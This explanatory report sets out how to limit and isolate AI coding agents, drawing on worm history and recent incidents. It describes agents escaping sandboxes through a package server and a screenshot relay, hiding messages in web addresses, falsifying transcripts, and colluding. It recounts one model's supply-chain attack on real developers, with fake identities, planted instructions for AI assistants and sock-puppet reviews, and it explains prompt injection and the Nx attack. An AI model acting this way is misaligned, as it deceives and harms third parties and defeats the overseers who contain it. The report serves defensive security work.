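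Auto mode allows edits to files inside the project and actions on a fixed list, such as reading files. A classifier checks everything else in two stages. The first stage is fast, gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, a slower stage reasons about the action and makes the final decision. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so they can't influence it. After three denials in a row or twenty in total, the agent has to return to a person, or stop if nobody is there.

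On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages combined blocked 0.4%. But the combined system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, while the first stage alone missed 6.6%. With so few cases, the combined system's true miss rate on similar actions could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in the missed cases the classifier had usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

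Auto mode did much better than people in the experiment with the testers, blocking 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed, so asking a tired user to check everything the classifier allows would have added very little. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions also favors auto mode. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users had chosen their own mode and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

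The results are far worse when instructions are vague. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test built from deliberately ambiguous tasks. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's permission and blocked 20% of those that stayed within it. Some of the missed actions skipped the classifier, but the classifier also missed 70% of the unpermitted actions that reached it. Because the tasks were chosen to be ambiguous, the 81% figure does not predict the miss rate in ordinary work. It suggests that a reviewing model depends on a well-written task as much as the agent does.

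Each review adds a short delay and uses some computing power, and a false alarm usually leads to one retry. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions included a denial, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes than others, though this may be because busier developers are more likely to choose it.

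Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Someone who approves one database change a week is in a different position from someone answering a fiftieth request that day, so this advice need not conflict with the testers' 13.6%. Developers can sensibly leave routine and forbidden actions to fixed rules, uncertain ones to a reviewing model, and only the few that nobody can undo to a person.

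### Permissions for a small web service

Suppose a hairdresser's booking website has a live database, a practice copy with invented customers, and a code repository. An agent fixes bugs, updates libraries and investigates errors. It has its own account on each service, and its credentials expire after each job. The table gives the worst outcome that each grant still allows, assuming the services enforce it correctly.

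| Resource | What the agent may do | Who or what approves | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | Read everything and write to its own branches, but not to the main version or the build settings | Fixed rule | The agent leaks the code, or hides a flaw that a reviewer misses |
| Automated tests | Run them on a machine that holds no passwords | Fixed rule | Wasted computing time |
| Practice site and database | Change or delete anything | Fixed rule | Half a day spent rebuilding the copy |
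| Software libraries | Install new ones on the practice site | Reviewing model | A malicious library alters the practice site and enters a proposed release |
| Error logs | Read the past week, with customer details removed | Fixed rule | A leak of any details the filter missed |
| Live database, reading | Read appointment times and services, but not names or phone numbers | Fixed rule | A leak of the shop's schedule, or heavy queries that slow the site |
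| Live database, changes | Write a proposed change, which a person runs from another account after making a backup | A person | The person runs a harmful change, and the shop loses bookings made since the backup |
| New releases | Propose one, which the release system publishes with its own credential | A person | A flawed release exposes customer data |
| Live website | Restart it at most once an hour | Fixed rule | 24 short outages a day |
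| Backups, accounts and permissions | Nothing | Nobody can approve it during a job | None without a flaw in another service |

The bad release is probably the most serious entry, because the website's own code has to read names and phone numbers even though the agent can't. A change that looks harmless could make the site display them to strangers, so having a person review releases is worth the time. If the agent proposes five releases and one database change a week, and each takes ten minutes to check, the owner spends an hour a week on approvals.

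Before the agent's first job, someone should log in as the agent and attempt each forbidden action, including deleting a backup and granting itself a new role. They should do this on the practice copy where possible, in case an action that should be blocked succeeds. They should also search the agent's machine for old tokens and saved passwords, since one forgotten account-wide token would let the agent bypass every restriction in the table.

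## Limiting targets, spread and running time

A narrow permission limits what an agent can do in one action, but not how many times it acts, how many systems it reaches or how long it runs. People who wrote worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, faced the same problem long before AI agents existed. Some of them built in limits, and a few of those limits worked.

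### The Morris worm

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released his worm on 2 November 1988 to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. He wanted it to spread widely without slowing anyone's computer. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, the worm checked whether a computer already had a copy and normally did not add another. Morris worried that defenders would make their computers give a false "yes", so he had the worm copy itself anyway after one in seven "yes" answers. He also relied on shutdowns, which removed the copy running on a computer and typically happened every week or two.

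Adding a copy on one in seven repeat attempts was far too frequent because Morris underestimated how many times copies on other computers would try the same computer. At that rate, 70 repeat attempts add about ten extra copies. A computer restarted weekly could receive only about one repeat attempt a day if it was to gain no more than one extra copy between restarts.

The extra copies also make attempts of their own. If every copy makes seven repeat attempts an hour, each adds one more copy an hour on average, so the total doubles every hour. A computer that started with one copy would have about a thousand after ten hours, if it didn't crash first. With a rule of one in 70, reaching that number would have taken about three days. Limiting the total requires a fixed maximum, because a ratio only slows the growth.

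Nobody made an official count of the infected computers. The usual figure is 6,000, about a tenth of the internet at the time. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, traces this figure to press accounts that reportedly extrapolated from an estimate for one university. A Harvard researcher who questioned users put the number at 1,000 to 3,000 and the losses at between $100,000 and $10 million. The worm did no lasting damage because it didn't erase or alter files, not because of its copying limits. Experts told GAO that a slightly different version could have erased or altered them.

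When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend sent out instructions for killing the worm. By then the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, which security researchers found in 2010, targeted industrial equipment in Iran. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* reported about 100,000 infected computers by late September that year, roughly 60% of them in Iran, and infections in more than 155 countries. The count left out computers that could not contact the attackers' servers. Symantec also traced 12,000 infections to attacks on five organisations.

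Stuxnet checked for a particular industrial control system before changing any equipment. The security researcher Roel Schouwenberg writes in Vice's *NotPetya Ushered In a New Era of Malware* that the program spread widely but that its destructive part stayed confined to specific Iranian targets. The check prevented sabotage elsewhere, but owners of other infected computers still had to find and remove the program.

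The limits on spread achieved much less. One kind of Stuxnet copy deleted itself after its third infection. Like Morris's ratio, this rule limited each copy but not the total number of infections. If every copy produces three more, the tenth generation alone contains 59,049. Stuxnet was also set to stop infecting computers after 24 June 2012, but it had reached its first 100,000 about 21 months earlier.

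Symantec says the infections outside the target organisations were probably unintentional, but suggests that the attackers may have accepted them as necessary for reaching the right machines.

### WannaCry

The WannaCry attack, which locked computers and demanded a ransom, began on 12 May 2017. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts, which run hospitals and other services, although the health service was not its specific target. *NHS cyber attack*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, estimates that more than 19,000 appointments were cancelled. The total cost to the health service is unknown.

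Before encrypting a computer's files, WannaCry tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered, and it shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, noticed these attempts and registered the address to track infections. He recounts in MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) that he didn't know this had halted the attack, and that an employee at first told him it had set off the encryption. He settled the question by running the program with the address reachable and then with it blocked.

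Hutchins thinks WannaCry's creators included the address as a clumsy way to detect analysts' test environments, though many accounts call it a kill switch. It prevented a great deal of damage. According to the news site TechCentral, Hutchins's employer counted about 100 million blocked infection attempts, though one infected machine can make many.

Hutchins warned that someone could remove the check. Within three days a variant used a different address, and Check Point's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that the security company stopped the variant by registering that address too.

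The check was seriously flawed as a safety limit because WannaCry carried on unless it received a signal to stop, so a computer that couldn't reach the address had no protection. In Hutchins's test, blocking the address made the program lock his files. It is safer to let a program continue only while it keeps receiving permission, so that a broken connection stops it.

### NotPetya

NotPetya irreversibly destroyed data on the computers it reached. It began on 27 June 2017 among businesses that used a Ukrainian accounting program. Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* reports that it affected organisations in 65 countries and, by one unnamed expert's estimate, disabled about 500,000 computers in Ukraine alone. *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), published on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics blog, gives a damage estimate of $10 billion. It also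 found that the profitability of the victims' customers fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to similar firms, so the attack harmed companies whose computers it did not reach.

Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that the shipping company Maersk lost $300 million and, citing the security company ESET, that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. The 80% probably refers to infections. It can't be a share of the $10 billion, because $8 billion would have been about 7% of Ukraine's economy, and Maschmeyer puts the country's loss at about 0.5%.

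The attackers limited where NotPetya started by choosing Ukrainian accounting software, but this did not stop it from spreading worldwide. Researchers disagree about whether that spread was an accident. Maschmeyer calls it a loss of control, citing a forensic analysis which concluded that the attackers had underestimated how far the program would spread. It also hit Russia's state oil company, although the Irregular Warfare Initiative notes that nobody has measured the damage to Russia. Schouwenberg finds no evidence that the attackers tried to confine the program to Ukraine, and argues that they would have known foreign firms were among the targets. The White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary* called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate", which fits either view. The damage in Russia makes a misjudgment more plausible, but only the attackers' own plans could settle the question.

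The same attackers' next program, BadRabbit, could infect a computer only after a user accepted an installation, and it affected about 200 targets. Maschmeyer attributes its longer development (12 months, compared with six for NotPetya) to this added control, though two programs are too few to rule out other reasons. Limiting the number of infections did not confine them to Ukraine. About 65% of the victims were in Russia, possibly because the attackers used the wider infection as a decoy.

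### What changes with an agent

A worm's limits are fixed in its code. They may be badly chosen, but every copy applies them the same way, so Hutchins needed only two runs to learn how WannaCry's check worked. WannaCry also couldn't respond to being stopped, so somebody had to produce the variant with a new address.

An agent chooses each step after reading the result of the last one, so if it treats a limit as an obstacle, it may on its own look for another route or write a program that avoids the check. OpenAI's July agents, for example, soon found a new way to leave messages on the rebuilt package server.

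The same flexibility can also let an agent recognise that it has reached the wrong company and stop, which a worm without such a check can't do. One of Anthropic's models did this but rarely did it again in replays, so an operator can't rely on an agent to stop itself.

Developers have to enforce a limit outside the agent whenever breaking it could help the agent finish its task. This includes limits on targets, actions, spending, running time and copying, because an agent that is stuck can often make progress by exceeding any of these. Written instructions are enough for preferences, such as which of two permitted libraries to try first.

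"Outside" means somewhere the agent can't change, such as the harness, the service that receives its requests or the system that hosts its machine. A counter in a file on the agent's machine doesn't qualify. Neither does the agent's account of what it did, since some of the July agents learned to falsify their transcripts.

### Choosing the limits

The harness should compare the destination of every request with a target list and refuse anything that isn't on it. The list should contain exact addresses or accounts, because a name can belong to more than one company. Stuxnet's check suggests keeping a shorter list for actions that change something, so that an agent can read from some systems it can't alter. The network needs to enforce the same list, because one permitted command can start a program that contacts thousands of machines without those requests passing through the harness.

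Caps on actions and spending should be fixed totals for the whole job, counted across every agent that works on it. Separate caps for each agent are easy to get around, because an agent with a low cap can hand its work to one with a higher cap, as happened in July.

A cap of 1,000 actions would have ended two of Anthropic's runs, one by Claude Opus 4.7 and one by Claude Mythos 5, before they did harm. It would also have ended any legitimate exercise that needed more than 1,000 actions. It would not have protected PocketOS, whose database an agent deleted in nine seconds. Deletions, publications and messages to outsiders therefore need separate caps, which should be set to zero for many jobs.

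Capping the number of refused requests also helps, because an agent may keep trying after a refusal, as the one that tried to purge a calendar did. If the harness ends the job after a few refusals, the agent has less opportunity to search for a gap in the controls.

A time limit has to stop the agent and every program it has started. In Anthropic's tests, a time limit shut down the research model's practice target but not the model itself. The limit should also work when communication fails. The WannaCry worm kept spreading when it couldn't reach its kill-switch domain. To avoid this flaw, a scheduler outside the agent's machine can renew the job's permission every few minutes, and the host can stop the job if a renewal doesn't arrive. Shorter runs also give an agent less time to go out of scope.

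Operators may want to warn an agent that its time is nearly up so that it can save its work. Some of the July volunteers spent their last actions on something risky, so the harness should allow only saving and reporting after the warning.

Credentials should expire when the job ends, so that anything the agent leaves running loses its access. This fails if the agent can obtain new credentials, as some of the July agents did.

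The safest limit on how many other agents an agent may start is zero. If each agent may start two more, a single agent could become 2,047 after ten generations without any of them exceeding its limit. The operator also has to block indirect ways of starting agents, such as scheduled tasks, rented cloud machines and keys to an AI company's service. If a job would benefit from several agents, the operator can start them all at the beginning and make them share one set of caps.

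Suppose an agent has to update an outdated library in 30 of a company's projects overnight. In trials, a typical project took 50 actions and ten minutes and cost $1, so the whole job should take about 1,500 actions and five hours and cost about $30. The table gives reasonable starting values for the agent's limits.

| Setting | Value | Who or what enforces it | Cost in lost work |
|---|---|---|---|
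| Target list | The 30 projects and the company's library registry | Harness and network | A project that needs another source waits until morning |
| Actions | 200 per project and 3,000 in total | Harness | Each project abandoned at its cap wastes about 40 minutes and $4 |
| Proposed changes | One per project, with no deletions outside the agent's own copy | Code repository | A person has to correct a poor first attempt |
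| Spending | $60 in total | The AI company's billing system | Projects not reached before the money runs out wait for approval |
| Refused requests | The job ends after five | Harness | One missing entry in the target list can end the whole job early |
| Running time | Eight hours, with permission renewed every five minutes | Scheduler and host | If the scheduler fails after an hour, about four hours of work remain undone |
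| Credentials | Expire after eight hours, and the agent cannot renew them | Each service | A job that spends more than three hours waiting may not finish |
| Further agents | None | Harness, host and account permissions | The job takes five hours, compared with about 1 hour 40 minutes for three agents |

The refusal cap will probably be the most annoying cap at first, because an incomplete target list will trigger it on ordinary work. A few supervised daytime runs should reveal most of the missing entries. When a job reaches a cap, somebody should read what the agent was doing before raising it. The project may be large enough to need 300 actions, or the agent may have spent the last 150 trying to get around a missing password.

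## Isolating the agent's machine and network

Programs that an agent starts can bypass the harness and its target list, but they can do only what their machine and network allow. Isolation tightens those limits. It has to cover both the machine and the network, because a program can do harm through the files and software on its own machine or by contacting other machines, and a strong barrier against one does little to prevent the other.

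The model usually runs on the AI company's computers rather than on the agent's machine. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes the usual arrangement, in which a model's tool use, such as running code it has written, takes place inside a sandbox. The harness can stay outside the sandbox. It needs internet access to reach the model, but the agent's commands may not need any. If a developer runs both on one machine, the agent can use the harness's connection and may find the API key that model use is billed to.

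### Four kinds of isolation

Process restrictions are the lightest kind of isolation. A process is a running program. The operating system can run the agent's processes under an account with few rights and refuse certain requests, such as opening files outside one folder. The processes still use the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls files, memory and devices. The agent can also read any folder that nobody thought to exclude.

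A container gives a group of processes its own view of the machine, with separate files, a separate list of running programs and usually a separate network address. It still relies on the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. A program can also escape through careless settings. For example, a developer may share a host folder with the container for convenience, or let the container send commands to the software that manages containers, which effectively gives it control of the host.

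A virtual machine runs a complete operating system, with its own kernel, on simulated hardware. A program that takes over that kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To escape, it must exploit a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that simulates the hardware. A hypervisor usually exposes much less for an attacker to exploit than a full kernel does.

Running the agent on a separate physical computer also removes the hypervisor as an escape route. The agent could then escape only through the computer's connections, such as the office network, a shared disk or the account someone uses to administer it.

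| Kind | What it shares with the host | What it costs | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The kernel, installed software, and any files and network the rules leave open | Almost no speed or memory, but time to write the rules | An agent that edits code while its developer watches |
| Container | The kernel | About a second to start, and little memory | Routine builds with no valuable credentials on the host |
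| Virtual machine | The processor, the memory chips and the hypervisor | Memory for a second operating system, and up to a minute to start (stripped-down versions start in under a second) | Overnight jobs and unfamiliar code |
| Separate computer | Only what someone connects to it | Buying and maintaining it, and wiping it between jobs | Security tests with the model's safeguards off |

This ranking applies only to protecting the host. An agent on a separate computer connected to the office network may be able to attack a customer database that an agent in a container with no network connection can't reach.

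OpenAI's July tests combined several kinds of isolation. Each agent worked in a container inside a virtual machine, and network controls restricted outbound connections. OpenAI reports that on 9 July one agent gained full administrator rights on its virtual machine, and that a second agent did the same independently later that night. The second agent then tried to connect to the internet from the virtual machine. The network controls blocked the connection as designed, but they allowed contact with the package server, so the agent went through that server instead.

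A sandbox can also reveal information about its operator to the agent. In April 2026 AISI described putting an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. Machine names, user folders and old logs can reveal such details, so it is better to build a sandbox from a clean system than from a copy of somebody's laptop.

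### Outbound access by allow list

Outbound access is a machine's ability to open connections to other networks. An allow list limits it to named destinations and blocks all others. A list of forbidden sites can't reliably stop an agent that searches for alternatives, because nobody can list every site that might help it.

In a typical set-up, the firewall around the agent's machine blocks all outgoing connections except those to a gateway, a separate computer that forwards approved traffic. When a program requests a website, the gateway connects to it and passes back the reply only if the site's name is on a list of approved sites. The gateway should also handle the lookups that turn names into numeric addresses, because a lookup sends a few characters to an outside server even if no connection follows. The agent must not be able to change the firewall or the gateway. If the firewall runs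 on the agent's own machine, the agent can turn it off once it gains administrator rights there.

An allowlist entry can permit much more than it appears to. Allowing GitHub gives an agent access to millions of projects on a site where anyone with an account can publish material. Allowing a site that opens other pages on request, such as a translation or screenshot service, comes close to allowing the whole web. OpenAI found that during the July attack, one workload used a public screenshot service as a relay and read the answer from the resulting picture.

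Restricting the agent to downloads closes some of these gaps, because the agent can no longer upload files or post forms, but it doesn't prevent all communication. OpenAI found that agents had sent one another messages during training by writing them into web addresses, which a shared page then recorded. Each message would have looked like an ordinary page request at the gateway.

### When "no internet" is false

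After the July attack, OpenAI stated that the test environment had not given the models direct internet access. That was accurate, but the models could reach the internet through the package server. A firewall that checks only the agent's own connections does not detect this, because the agent never connects to anything outside the environment. OpenAI now calls this "transitive" access.

The package server was itself a safety measure. OpenAI had set it up to keep containers from contacting public software registries directly, which was supposed to reduce outside access and make installation more reliable.

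A cache, which keeps copies of web pages and supplies them on request, can have the same problem. Some of OpenAI's research workloads had a web cache that could fetch internet content under central controls. The agents that created a repository on Hugging Face in May went online through this cache. One agent then set up a small program on the platform that could fetch other websites for it without those controls.

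The safest package server has no outside connection. Another machine, which the agent can't reach, downloads approved packages and copies them across. An agent that takes over the server gets the packages stored there but still can't reach the internet. The drawback is that a job that needs a missing library has to wait until someone adds it. If that happens too often, the operator can let the server fetch new packages from one registry, and accept the risk that an agent could exploit a flaw in the server to reach beyond that registry.

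Operators can find indirect paths out of the network by listing every service the agent can contact, then everything each of those services can contact, and so on until the list stops growing. Suppose an agent's allow list contains only a package server, a code repository and a log collector, all inside the company. Each could still give the agent a route out, because the package server downloads from a public registry, the repository starts automatic builds on a machine with an open connection, and the log collector sends alerts by email.

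A plain mistake can also make "no internet" false, as it did in the tests that Irregular built.

### The UK AI Security Institute's July test

AISI deliberately gave its agents access to the open internet, partly so that they could download tools. Virtual machines kept the agents away from the institute's other systems. The institute was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, with an existing one. It tested seven models across the two ranges in 122 runs, asking each agent to solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data.

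Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their 44 runs combined.

A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions as part of one effort. Willison reproduces the sequence, which spans about 34 hours, from AISI's technical report. The agent searched GitHub for words related to its task and found a real open-source project that it appears to have mistaken for part of the exercise. It decided on a supply-chain attack, which means planting harmful code in software that other people install. It then opened an account and submitted a change to the project, describing the change as a fix for a crash.

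The project's maintainers had to approve the change, so the agent researched them and invented several people to pressure them. It emailed both maintainers under false names and sent files through an online transfer service. It hid instructions for AI coding assistants in a bug report. It also posted a fake automated message, meant for the next AI agent to read the page, saying the change was approved and only needed merging.

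A suspicious member of the public ran the code in their own closed environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. It then used a second account to post a supposedly independent review that found nothing wrong, and thanked that account for its help. A summary of its reasoning shows it planned to wait a few minutes between the two posts so they would not look coordinated. It also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. A human maintainer rejected the change.

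The agent had noticed signs that the developers were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that GitHub was probably "genuinely real". The agent still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test.

In other runs, agents in separate virtual machines used the open connection to share information. One Mythos 5 agent published the login details of its GitHub account so that others on the same challenge could use them, and left written instructions for working together. Later agents found and used this material. The nine Mythos 5 runs are therefore not independent failures, and the gap between Mythos 5 (21% of runs) and GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) is a poor measure of the difference between the models. iTnews reports that the GPT-5.6 Sol agent used public tunnelling services, which make a machine behind a firewall reachable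 from outside, to connect to attack tools on its own machine.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff received an alert about data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Within minutes the team running the test began reviewing the agent's actions, and within an hour it had ended every run and isolated the machines. The team responded quickly once alerted, but the discovery came late. The test had no monitoring of its own, and the alert came from the institute's general security monitoring. An agent that had used only ordinary web traffic might have gone unnoticed for longer.

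AISI found no lasting harm, though some actions had limited real effects. It gives much of the credit to people outside the institute, including the maintainer who refused the change and the stranger who opened the code in a safe place. It says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert, with no technical barrier to back them up.

### Old mistakes or new abilities

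Willison was surprised to learn that the agents had no network sandbox. He found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and disabled safeguards attacked real targets. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues more broadly that security standards many years old would have prevented the year's testing failures, and that the models did not outsmart the people running them.

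Restricting a test machine to the sites it needs is ordinary practice, and before its incident AISI already did so in all its evaluations except cyber tests. It had accepted the risk of wider access in cyber tests of earlier generations of models, and it admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough.

The argument fits OpenAI's case less well. OpenAI did restrict its machines, and its agents got out through flaws that the package server's maker did not yet know about, so installing updates promptly would not have closed them. The old rule that one compromised server should not give access to everything else would still have helped. But intruders can now spend more effort looking for a way past the restrictions. The package server was safe enough for ordinary software, but it had to withstand thousands of agents with days to examine it.

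Waiting for better-behaved models is a poor alternative to isolation. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In its later study of its own incident, AISI (2026) examines the model's conduct closely but still says that a test environment must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

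### Three responses

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and decided to resume them only after it had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and changed how it designed the tests and their environments. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), which AISI published on 1 October, reports that the institute had made all three changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cyber security agency, and could resume most of its testing. The work took about nine weeks.

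According to Anthropic, the institute no longer gives agents open internet access by default in its cyber tests. Under the policy that AISI set out in August, staff have to justify giving an agent a connection. New live monitoring is supposed to flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen, and the redesign includes checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. AISI describes these changes as the first phase of continuing work, and they cover "most" testing rather than all of it.

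In its August report, OpenAI assumes that an agent will sometimes take over its machine or a service it uses, and bases its plans on that. High-risk code has to run in virtual machines. Two separate layers restrict the code's network connections, one around the sandbox and one around the whole cluster of machines. Further controls are meant to stop an agent, or a service it has taken over, from changing its own network limits. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services agents can still reach.

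Under the new rules, high-risk workloads cannot reach the internet, either directly or through other systems. They may use only a cached service, and only where a workflow needs it. Other research work may fetch live pages through that service if OpenAI approves the case. This is sensible, but agents had already used an earlier cache for an unintended purpose in May, and the new design depends heavily on how well OpenAI has secured the service. The company is building tools that use its own models to look for such weaknesses, and in July AISI similarly used AI models to search its research platform for configuration mistakes.

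The Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November. It is for organisations that test agents for cyber security work, especially where the agents can run code or use credentials, or where testers have turned off the model's safeguards. It advises them to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access, to use short-lived credentials that can be revoked quickly, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It warns against relying solely on prompts or safeguards built into the model.

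All three agree that the environment must contain the agent even if it ignores its instructions. They also recommend that operators learn from incidents and look for weaknesses before an agent finds them.

OpenAI and AISI differ most on internet access. OpenAI bans it for high-risk work except through the cache, whereas AISI allows a connection when it is justified, to keep its ranges realistic. AISI also emphasises the task itself more. OpenAI can afford several layers of its own infrastructure, while the Australian advice is general enough for an organisation that rents its machines.

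The Australian guidance does not cover production environments, where most small companies would use an agent. These companies also need less strict isolation, because their agents usually fix software and run with the model's safeguards on. Even so, most of the measures have a cheap equivalent.

| Measure | Who adopted or recommends it | Version for a small company |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines for high-risk code | OpenAI | Rent a fresh virtual machine for each job and delete it afterwards |
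| Two layers of network control | OpenAI | Use the cloud provider's firewall and a separate gateway, with different administrator logins |
| Safer supporting services | OpenAI | Keep a copy of approved libraries on a server with no internet connection |
| Internet access only with a justification | AISI | Record a reason and an end date for each entry on the allow list |
| Tasks with a confirmed solution | AISI | Check that the agent has every file and login its job requires |
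| A rehearsed shutdown | *Securing AI testing environments* | Practise deleting the machine and revoking its credentials |

A company with one developer might need two or three days to set this up, and perhaps half an hour a week to add libraries and remove old entries. The separate gateway is the easiest measure to postpone, because the provider's firewall alone provides most of the protection if it blocks everything by default and the agent's machine holds no credential that can change its rules.

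### Layers that fail together

Two layers protect a system better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a virtual machine and a firewall each fail once in 100 runs (the figures are invented). If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 runs (1/100 × 1/100).

Now suppose both layers make an exception for the same package server, and once in 200 runs an agent takes over that server and gets past both. The total probability of an escape becomes:

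1/200 + (199/200 × 1/10,000) ≈ 0.0051

That is about 51 escapes in 10,000 runs, compared with one for the independent layers alone. The shared server accounts for 98% of the escapes. It raises the chance of at least one escape in 1,000 runs from about 10% to more than 99%.

Adding a third layer barely helps if it makes the same exception for the server. If that layer also fails once in 100 runs, it lowers the total from 51 to 50. Making the server ten times harder to take over would instead lower it from 51 to six. An operator with a week to spend on isolation should therefore spend it on the weaknesses the layers share.

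Besides relying on a shared service, the two layers may share an administrator password or a mistaken setting that somebody copied into both. Their failures are also linked because an agent that has broken out of its virtual machine is persistent and probably skilful, so it is more likely to get past the firewall than the firewall's usual failure rate suggests. If the virtual machine fails in one run out of 100, and the firewall fails in one out of ten of those cases, both layers fail together once in 1,000 runs, even without a shared server. And if agents can leave one another messages, all of them can use a flaw that one of them finds, so an estimate of the number of runs between escapes is no longer reliable.

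Nobody can measure these probabilities precisely for a real system, though tests are beginning to cover parts of the problem. In March 2026, AISI released SandboxEscapeBench, which it describes as the first benchmark to test systematically whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. Such a benchmark can show that a given model is able to exploit a known weakness, but not that there are no unknown weaknesses, which is what an operator would most like to know.

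OpenAI expects "minimal, if any, paths outward" if agents take over an entire cluster, which stops short of promising that there will be none. That caution is reasonable after an attack in which agents used several previously unknown flaws. Because barriers can fail, the data a small company keeps behind them still matters. If the agent's machine holds no customer records or lasting credentials, an escape does less damage, whichever layer fails.

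### Checks before each deployment

Developers can test most of the isolation by logging in as the agent, which is also a good way to check its permissions. The tests should contact only systems that the company owns or has permission to use.

| Check | How to do it | Hold the deployment if |
|---|---|---|
| Direct connections | Try to reach an outside server that the company owns but has not put on the list, first by name and then by numeric address | Either attempt gets an answer |
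| Indirect connections | Ask each permitted service to fetch a page from the same server | The server records a visit |
| Internal systems | Try the customer database, the office file server and the cloud provider's internal service for issuing credentials | Any of them accepts the connection |
| Separation between agents | Leave a file or a folder name on every permitted service, then look for it from a second sandbox | The second sandbox can see it |
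| Control of the limits | Try to change the firewall, the gateway's list and the virtual machine's settings | Any change succeeds |
| Leftovers | Search the machine for credentials, staff names and logs from earlier jobs | The search finds any the job does not need |
| Security updates | Compare the versions of the operating system, gateway and package server with their makers' latest fixes | A security fix is missing |
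| Emergency stop | Start a harmless program that keeps running in the background, then use the stop procedure | The program or its credential still works a minute later |

A script can run nearly all of these checks in a few minutes, so developers have little reason to skip them when only the task has changed. The indirect check needs the most patience, because a service that rejects a plain request to fetch a page may still fetch it when the request takes another form. The results also go out of date, because a new entry on the allow list can open a new path, and a more capable model may find one that its predecessor missed. A change of model is therefore a good time to reconsider whether the agent needs the connection at all.

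## When an outsider takes over an agent or deploys one to attack

Even a well-isolated agent has to read some text written by strangers, such as bug reports or web pages. An attacker can put instructions in that text, which reaches the agent over a connection the operator deliberately allowed. If the agent follows the instructions, the attacker can use its permissions. Criminals and intelligence services also run their own agents, so a developer who never deploys one may still have to defend a system against theirs.

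### How planted text takes control

Prompt injection works because a model receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's words as one text. The harness can label the parts, and AI companies train their models to respect the labels, but the model still uses the whole text to choose its next action. Programmers solved a similar problem in databases by sending commands and data separately, so that a database never runs a customer's name as a command, but language models have no equivalent separation.

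Filters and special training stop many planted instructions, but an attacker can keep rewording them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. They got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the inventors of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Even a filter that let through one attempt in 1,000 would probably fail at least once against an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts.

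### Nx, Cline and an evaluation sandbox

In August 2025, attackers misused coding agents through Nx, a build tool with about 6 million installations a week, without needing to plant text for the agents to find. According to *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account (Strumpflohner, 2025), the attackers exploited a flaw in an automated check of code submitted by outsiders to obtain the token that Nx used to publish on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. On 26 August they published infected versions of Nx, which searched each computer for sensitive data and posted it in public GitHub repositories.

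The infected packages also looked for coding agents installed on the computer. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI coding agents for malware in the Nx malicious package* reports that the packages tried Anthropic's, Google's and Amazon's agents, starting them with settings that bypassed their safeguards and instructing them to search the disk for sensitive files. Ordinary malware can do this search too, but an agent can probably find secrets in places the attacker did not think to list.

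Strumpflohner says the packages were available for four hours, while Kurmi (2025), writing for the security company StepSecurity, says just over five. A personal blog post, *The s1ngularity npm Attack* (2025), reports that the attack affected 2,180 GitHub accounts and exposed 7,200 repositories and 2,349 working credentials.

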